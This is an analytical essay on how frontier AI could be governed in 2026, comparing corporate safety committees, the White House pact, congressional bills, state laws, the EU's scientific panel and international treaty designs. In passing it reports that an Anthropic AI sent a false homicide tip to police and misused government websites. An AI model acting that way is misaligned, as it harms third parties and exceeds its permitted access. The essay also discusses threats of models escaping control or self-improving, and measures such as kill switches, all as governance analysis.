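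|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, on an internal group's advice | The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | The OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Management | The board, a majority of which the trust can come to elect | The trustees, subject to a supermajority of stockholders |
| Meta | Management, under criteria that independent directors approve | The independent directors, by review | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg in control |

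Formal power may also fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return, and within five days the board agreed to bring him back. The dispute was not about a particular release, and OpenAI has since changed its board and its structure. Still, a committee that halted a valuable product would face the same staff and many of the same investors.

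### A professor on the committee

Of these structures, OpenAI's committee comes closest to university oversight. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it when the Associated Press profiled him in November 2025. The committee then had four members, including Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Under the Delaware terms, the chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company board's meetings as an observer.

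Someone in Kolter's position can see unreleased results that outside academics could not obtain, question the staff who produced them, and vote to delay a model. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a delay until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

A professor on a company committee can inspect and can help stop a release, but cannot publish, which is the power academics normally rely on. Other scientists therefore cannot check the evidence or learn why the committee accepted it. The chair also depends on company staff to run the tests and has only one vote among several. He sits as an individual, so the role does not give Carnegie Mellon a share in oversight. The university has no say in what he does and no right to name a successor, and the company's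 own nonprofit can give his seat to someone else.

### From one company's rules to an industry's

A deeper problem with these internal checks is that each binds only one company. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that competition prevents safety. A company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers. It may then lose the investors who would fund its next model. His example is Anthropic, which explained its February decision by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He proposes that the industry write binding rules for all its members, under government oversight.

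The industry already had an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The companies and several philanthropists also created a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, some of it at universities. This work is useful, especially the exchange of information, since a weakness in one model often exists in others. But the forum cannot compel its members to act, so it cannot solve the problem that Thomas describes.

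The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be more ambitious. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies gave up on federal supervision when the draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan, with a hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

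According to Stan, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its name was still tentative in late September, and the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive. Nobody had explained how it would enforce its standards.

The loss of federal supervision matters most for enforcement. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires nearly all of them to join it and because the SEC backs its decisions. A developer could leave a private authority or never join. Government backing would also give members some protection from antitrust law, under which agreements between competitors to hold back their products are suspect. A private body therefore runs less legal risk in setting tests than in coordinating a slowdown, although competing developers would find a slowdown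 hardest to achieve alone.

### The White House pact, clause by clause

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed another set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). The six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

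*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the text's four clauses at length. The text gave no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Clause | What each company promises | Dates agreed in December |
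|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | A roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| 2. Internal team | To empower a team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Team formed by December 31, 2026 |
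| 3. Outside assessment | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |
| 4. Board committee | To have a committee of independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditors | A first compliance meeting, as an aim, by January 31, 2027 |

The first clause is the broadest, but each company decides what counts as a robust control. The second separates the people who run the controls from those who check them. This is a normal precaution in banking, but both groups still report within the same company. Under the fourth, all six signatories would have a committee similar to the one OpenAI already had. At Meta and other companies with a dominant founder, the committee's value will depend on how independent the directors are in practice.

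Only the third clause brings in outsiders, and its wording limits them. An auditor who finds that a weak control works as the company intended has nothing to report. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. A university laboratory could qualify as an "evaluator", but the clause as quoted gives it no right to publish. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies must also hire them before the Standards Authority, which is meant to certify auditors, is likely to be operating, so the first auditors will probably start without a common qualification.

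Trump called the pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Zuckerberg described it as a start, not the only thing the industry would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the pact a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The pact did produce commitments and dates within ten weeks.

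The government still plays some role. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had misused government websites. The task force then declared that companies must report such incidents and remedy the harm, and that this was "not optional", according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). It is unclear what legal power the task force would use against a company that refused. But companies that depend on government contracts, chips and export licences may not want to risk refusing, so the pact may bind them somewhat more than its text suggests.

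### Objections from outside the companies

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who is now at Brookings, is among the most persistent critics of self-regulation. He once ran the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries, so he knows self-regulation firsthand. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the pact lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The wording of the pact's third clause supports his objection. He argues more generally in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "Power does not regulate itself". Google, Amazon and Meta all give money to Brookings, as the same article discloses, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as partisan.

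In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler recommended accepting the shared system of standards that the companies' leaders offered the G7 governments in June 2026, provided that governments and civil society take part in writing the standards and that the results are enforceable. This answers the argument from expertise well, because companies could contribute what they know to the rules without deciding whether they had obeyed them. It answers the argument from speed less well, because a standard that needs the agreement of several governments will take longer to write and revise.

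Smaller developers fear instead that the rules will favor the companies that write them. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they protect. The worry has a sound economic basis, because audits and testing cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one and so take a bigger share of the small company's revenue. A standard that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would also effectively ban open weights, because developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

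Gomez has an obvious interest in the matter, since he competes with the companies he accuses. The usual reply is that a threshold would exempt less advanced models, as Hassabis intends. This protects a small developer only until its model passes the threshold, after which the developer must satisfy a body that its largest rivals founded and pay for. Independent directors, an outside appeal and fees based on revenue would reduce the problem, but the companies have not said whether the Standards Authority will have any of these.

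Anthropic, the company with perhaps the most elaborate internal checks, drew the harshest attack. On November 18, 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called it "not a safe AI company". The statement criticised Anthropic for warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped pause commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories include academics such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Other signatories want AI to develop faster, so the group probably agrees on little beyond the sentence they signed. The statement is a judgement about Anthropic's conduct and does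 not measure how its models compare with those of its rivals.

Anthropic had already answered this charge in general terms in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argued that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers need access to frontier models. Too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The essay conceded that such research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology. Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful or makes them hurry. There is some evidence for each view. Rivals published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but Anthropic later gave up its own pause commitments because of those rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a federal agency with the power to block releases,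 so the company and its critics agree on the main point, that voluntary restraint is not enough.

Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, as saying that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race will reduce the harm, because the public now bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Liability could strengthen self-government, since a company that expected to pay for the damage would have a financial reason to listen to its safety staff. But the law is unsettled. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Compensation also comes after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst accidents that these developers say are possible.

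## The case for a public regulator

If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had no part in the decision to release it. Democracies usually give such decisions to officials who answer to an elected government, follow published rules and can be taken to court. AI companies' executives are not elected, and neither are the professors who might share their powers. A public regulator would also act before harm occurs, unlike a lawsuit, and developers could not refuse to cooperate.

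Legislators define a regulator's powers and control its budget, and judges can overturn its decisions, so the public has some control over the agency even though its staff are unelected. Scientists on a joint board would also be unelected, but would have no comparable link to the public.

A separate argument is that the rules must be compulsory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). This shows that the rules must bind everyone, but not that a government agency must write them, since Congress could make every developer join a private body, as it does with brokers. The case for a public regulator therefore also depends on accountability.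 More than fifteen advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, made both arguments in a September letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to have the government, not the companies, set binding standards and to require independent audits.

Some of the people who build the models also want the government involved. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories know the systems well, and many presumably gain when their employers grow quickly, so their request deserves some weight. But they asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown or a regulator, and they may not be typical of their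 colleagues.

### Amodei's aviation-style agency

Anthropic supported only transparency laws until 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that while the dangers were still unclear, detailed rules risked creating pointless paperwork and missing the real problems. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed how much frontier models could do in cyberattacks.

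His model for a regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Any AI model above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. A government agency could run the tests itself, or authorise private organisations to run them and inspect those organisations.

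Aviation is a better model for the law on AI than for the science of testing it. AI testers lack the decades of accident investigations and the agreed engineering standards that aircraft inspectors rely on, and an AI system, unlike an airliner, can gain new abilities when someone connects it to a new tool. Amodei also writes that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then need stricter control.

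In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause, but proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and control of the industry's overall pace. Under these rules, the hypothetical model Heron would be scrutinized much earlier than under Hassabis's plan. Its developer would have to assess the risks when it began training Heron and again when it first used the model internally. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would examine the company's safety practices and risk controls. A government agency or licensed tester would test the model, and the government could halt training, internal use, or commercial release.

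Heron would then face a waiting period. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human involvement. He suggests that a model with much greater capabilities than earlier ones should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps to build the next. Stanton reports that Anthropic already makes its models wait 14 days. The legal wait would be roughly four to six times as long. The difference fits the argument for a law, because a company can wait much longer without falling behind if its rivals must wait just as long.

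The rule would be hard to write and even harder to enforce. Someone would have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable and what counts as helping to build the next one. According to Amodei, AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, so a ban on using AI to improve future models would have to distinguish that work from ordinary programming. Outsiders cannot see how a company uses a model internally, so enforcing the waiting period would depend on the embedded evaluators.

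A statute can also be much weaker than the essay that inspired it. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic described the draft as the policy it had promoted since June.

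Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's bill much weaker than a rival bill in the House and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. The word "imminent" seems badly suited to this technology, because testers might find that a model makes a biological attack considerably more likely over several years without being able to show that anyone is about to attempt one. The November principles refer instead to "an unacceptable risk to the public", which gives officials more room to act, including arbitrarily.

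### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

OpenAI also accepts that democratic governments should set the rules, but it would give the regulator less power. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's June proposal, calls for strengthening CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official.

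Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

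In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's paper, Khan (2026) observes that under this arrangement the requirement binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. An underfunded CAISI would miss deadlines, and models would be released unexamined. The deadline does protect developers from indefinite delays. Congress could keep that protection and reduce the risk of unexamined releases by letting CAISI extend a deadline once, provided it published its reasons.

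The plan is stronger on what happens between releases. Certified outside assessors would periodically examine developers' security, their internal use of advanced models and their progress towards recursive self-improvement. But as Khan notes, there is no agreed way to measure that progress yet. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop one with the developers, academic researchers and others, so the companies would help design a measure used to assess them.

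Compulsory publication could still have some effect. A developer that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to admit it, and customers, insurers and courts could take that into account. That may be enough for moderate risks, but it is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe, because the public would read the warning at about the time the model became available.

### Three bills in Congress

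*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress at the start of December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which revises a bill that she and Republican Jay Obernolte backed in July. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, sponsors the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy.

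| Power | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator, when it decides what earns approval | The government, which can also limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Inspect and test | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use |
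| Publish | Developers; the July version included model cards and incident reports | Schiff has called for monitors who report risks and ensure transparency | Developers, through safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Stop | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release, and can issue emergency orders |

The bills differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under FRONTIER and SAFE, a model can go on the market unless the government acts to block it. MONITOR would create a licensing system, so a model would stay off the market until officials approved it. Licensing is safer if the regulator is overworked, but more dangerous to companies if the regulator is hostile.

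SAFE would give the government the most power. It would let CAISI require companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of their research, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as the power to forbid fully automated AI development. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs explained her reasons in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

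Schiff (2026) makes a more historical case in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, arguing that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves. He favours independent monitors inside AI companies, which overlaps with Amodei's position on inspection, but his bill goes further on approval.

### What the states already require

While Congress debates, three states have passed laws on frontier models. The laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require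 annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Of the five powers, the states have mainly used the power to make developers publish more, and Illinois has added a form of inspection. Still, these are the only mandatory American rules for frontier models, and how officials apply them matters outside those states. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

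OpenAI wants Congress to copy the state laws and then override them where they cover the same risks. One national rule would be simpler for developers. But as Khan explains, if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working tests, there would be a period with neither. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, made a similar complaint about the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. He called it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, so this objection does not apply to them.

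### Europe's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving academics a legal role in overseeing frontier models. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of independent experts to support the European Commission's AI Office. The article reserves no seats for universities, but members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This rule excludes the companies' own staff and makes academics obvious candidates.

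The Commission chooses the panel's members for their current scientific or technical expertise. It consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, on the panel's size, and must ensure a fair balance of gender and geography. In 2025 it invited applications for up to 60 places, with renewable terms of two years. Universities and scientific academies have no right to nominate members, so the panel's independence from companies is better protected than its independence from the Commission.

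Article 68 also bars members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone, and requires each of them to protect confidential information and publicly declare their interests. The AI Office has to manage possible conflicts. A strict reading of independence from "any provider" would exclude a professor who owns part of a small AI company, even one that builds nothing near the frontier. The article leaves open whether a research grant from a developer would also breach independence. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to keep industry money away from safety specifications raises the same difficulty.

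The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a *qualified alert* under Article 90. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that the model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the facts and the panel's reasons.

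After receiving an alert and informing the AI Board, the Commission may demand documents, evaluate the model and request restrictions. It may also place the model in the systemic-risk category, which gives the provider extra duties to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. An alert can therefore extend these duties to a model that falls below the Act's compute threshold.

Suppose university biologists on the panel find that a model on general sale gives unusually good help with a dangerous virus. They can do more than publish a paper and hope the company responds. If their colleagues agree, the panel can take the matter to an authority that can fine the company for withholding documents. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs for its work, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate the model.

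Under Article 90, the Commission "may" act on an alert but does not have to, although ignoring a reasoned warning from its own scientific panel would look very bad if harm followed. The article does not require anyone to make an alert public, so outsiders may not know whether the panel has issued one. The office that receives alerts also has few staff to follow them up. The panel can start an inspection or a test, and its members may take part, but the Commission decides whether to restrict a model.

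### Objections to a public regulator

Companies often reply that officials do not know enough. Amodei partly agrees, noting that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. But governments have some knowledge that companies lack, including classified intelligence and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Khan adds that with only about five frontier laboratories to examine, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry.

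*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private verifiers because adequate tests do not exist yet. The best independent work comes from a few small organisations that depend on the access they can negotiate, and a licensing system would attract money and talent to the field. This is a reasonable argument about how to build the science of testing, but it does not support leaving decisions with developers, who also lack adequate tests.

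CAISI's insecure position is a more practical worry. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission in June 2025. It had no statute of its own to prevent this. The Great American AI Act would have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That would have protected the organisation better than its director, whereas the FAA's administrator has a five-year term. Scientists who could earn far more at a company may hesitate to join a body whose purpose can change with an election.

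The charge of slowness is largely fair. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House and none had reached the floor. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Even after a law passes, carrying it out can take years. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, under which officials had still not settled what counted as a reportable incident four years later.

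Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If President Trump signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, which is a long delay when developers now release new models every few months. The emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately. This is sensible because officials could use a simple power while they developed the detailed rules. But without evaluators, the Commerce Secretary would have to rely on what companies and whistleblowers reported.

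A public agency can also fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse Anthropic of seeking such regulatory capture. An agency that needs the leading companies' models, methods and former employees will hear mostly from those companies. Khan recommends the ordinary protections of American administrative law, under which an agency must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for its decision. These steps help protect the agency from capture, but they also slow it down.

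Under Anthropic's October draft, a developer could pay its own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the results. This would prevent an open bribe, but a company could still choose a more lenient evaluator the following year unless the government assigned evaluators. SAFE avoids this problem by using government staff, though evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook or hope to work there.

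Political misuse seems to me the most serious objection, because the power to block models could be used against companies that a president dislikes. But officials can already intervene without an established procedure, as the government's sudden freeze of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed, so a statute could make abuse less likely than it is now. Amodei would limit the blocking power to named dangers and require a defined administrative process, to prevent what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Written reasons, a published technical assessment and a quick appeal to a court would also help. Yet every restriction that stops a president from punishing a company also gives a careless company something to argue in court, as the October draft shows.

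### What universities would do

Under Amodei's plan, a university laboratory could apply to become a licensed tester, or its scientists could work as embedded evaluators. With access like an employee's, they would see far more than academics normally do, but they would probably also have to keep what they saw confidential. OpenAI's plan offers academics more familiar work. CAISI could give grants to academic centres that develop evaluations, researchers could help design measures of self-improvement, and scientists could spend a limited period in government. Developers could also share a model with independent researchers before CAISI finished its review.

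FRONTIER and MONITOR would create a market for independent verification. Universities could supply it with methods and trained people, and some might set up their own verifiers. They are an imperfect fit for this work, because verification means repeating standard tests to a deadline, while universities reward new findings. Under SAFE, government employees would do the testing, so academics would contribute mainly by joining them or developing their tests. The state laws impose no duties on universities, but researchers can check the frameworks that developers must publish.

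Members of the EU panel, by contrast, can issue warnings without a contract from a developer or an instruction from the regulator. Any of the three bills could create an American version in a few lines that establish a panel of independent scientists, give it a right to request evidence through the regulator, and require the regulator to answer its warnings in public. That last requirement would go beyond Article 90.

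## The case for an international project, and for not building AGI yet

A national regulator can control only the companies that develop or sell AI in its territory. Any of the three bills in Congress would restrain American developers but do little to restrain a Chinese developer that did not sell in the United States. People in other countries would share the risks but have no vote on the rules. Two countries also control most of the world's AI compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

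Some people therefore want many states to build, own or license AGI together, and others want nobody to build it until scientists can show that it is safe.

### Who would own it, vote on it and stop it

| Design | Who owns the system | Who votes | Who does the science | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CERN for AI" | Member states, jointly | Member states | The project's own and visiting scientists | Member states |
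| Intelsat-style treaty | States and private investors | States, in proportion to their shares | Companies under contract | A majority of votes; founding states, through kill switches |
| Partnership of middle powers | Member states | Left to the founders | Researchers at a few shared centres | Left to the founders |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Shareholders, some with many votes per share | The company | The company and its host government |
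| Altman's forum | The companies, as now | Not specified | The companies, with outside experts to assess risks | Not specified; the forum could withhold access to models and markets |

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, and physicists from universities around the world run most of its experiments. A copy for AI would therefore give academics more of the work than any other design here. But people use the label "CERN for AI" for quite different plans. The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, called for a quick institutional response from scientists after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. That plan is mainly for doing science with AI and would not put anyone in control of AGI. Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, argues that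 a European version would amount to a constitution, because it would settle who owns and governs what.

The philosopher William MacAskill prefers the example of Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network. His draft treaty appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which help supply the world's chips. Other countries, including China, could join later.

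The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. Countries outside the project that kept to the same limit would receive some of the project's profits and access to its models, while countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead that it could stop for a few months at a dangerous point without losing its lead, but the limit looks too loose for that. It is ten times the figure Google suggested for defining a frontier model, so companies could keep building frontier models outside the project until its members lowered the limit, which the draft allows them to do.

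### A vote under the Intelsat-style treaty

Suppose the project has trained Heron, the hypothetical model from Hassabis's plan, and must decide whether to deploy it. The treaty divides the shares as follows:

- the United States holds 52%;
- the other eight founders hold 15% between them;
- countries that keep to the training limit receive 10%;
- the remaining 23% is for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote.

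Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model is a "major decision", which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

This example assumes that countries hold every share, that every share carries a vote, and that the eight smaller founders have equal stakes of 1.875%. If all nine founders want to deploy Heron, they have 67% of the votes, just above the 66.7% they need. If two of the smaller founders refuse, the other seven founders have 63.25% and need about 3.4 more percentage points from the remaining countries. If four founders refuse, the vote fails whatever anyone else does, because five founders in favour are too few. The United States can also block deployment by itself, since all the other countries together have 48%.

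The result could change if companies buy the 23%, because their shares carry no votes. MacAskill does not say whether the total number of votes shrinks to match. If it does, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and passes the two-thirds test alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought those shares. The United States would then need only the agreement of five other founders, so the founder rule protects the smaller states much better than the voting rule.

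The treaty does not list starting a training run as a major decision, so the United States could order a riskier successor to Heron unless the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, forbade it. MacAskill adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could combine the parts.

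### Middle powers, shareholders and a forum

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, is for countries that have strong researchers and some computing power but cannot keep up with the United States or China alone. It projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, amounts that several countries could pay together.

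The partnership would start far behind the United States in computing power. In October 2025 the other G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, about a fourteenth of the American total, though the EU plans five sites with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. The partnership would also have to buy most of its chips from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about recruiting researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes researchers who have moved to the United States, and many of them may not want to move back.

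This plan is mainly meant to make its members independent of foreign AI, and it includes little about who could stop a dangerous model. It would also add another competitor to the race that MacAskill's treaty is meant to end. Abecassis and colleagues expect a responsible project to attract researchers who distrust the companies, which might push the companies to behave better but might also just make them hurry.

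In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving companies in charge and spreading their ownership. People and governments everywhere, including America's rivals, could buy shares in the leading developer or developers, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. The host government would regulate the company and could forbid a release or stop development, but would promise not to seize it. Bostrom argues that a rival with a stake in the winner has less reason to race or to sabotage it, and that company law is better tested than any new treaty. His plan could also begin at once, since some developers already have public shareholders. Anthropic's planned stock market listing would be a step in this direction.

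Bostrom also defends the plan as fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The coefficient is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The difference is small, and it reflects wealth better than control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000, so a founder with one special share could outvote 999 ordinary ones. Foreign investors might receive most of the profits and still have almost no say in whether to release a model.

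Sam Altman's proposal changes even less about who builds AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he used a *Financial Times* article in July 2026 to call for a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Axios describes the forum as a body that would certify those countries and companies.

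Altman's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In February he told a summit in India that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). When he raised the forum with G7 leaders in June, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors to civilian nuclear sites, whereas the Financial Stability Board coordinates national regulators and cannot compel them to do anything.

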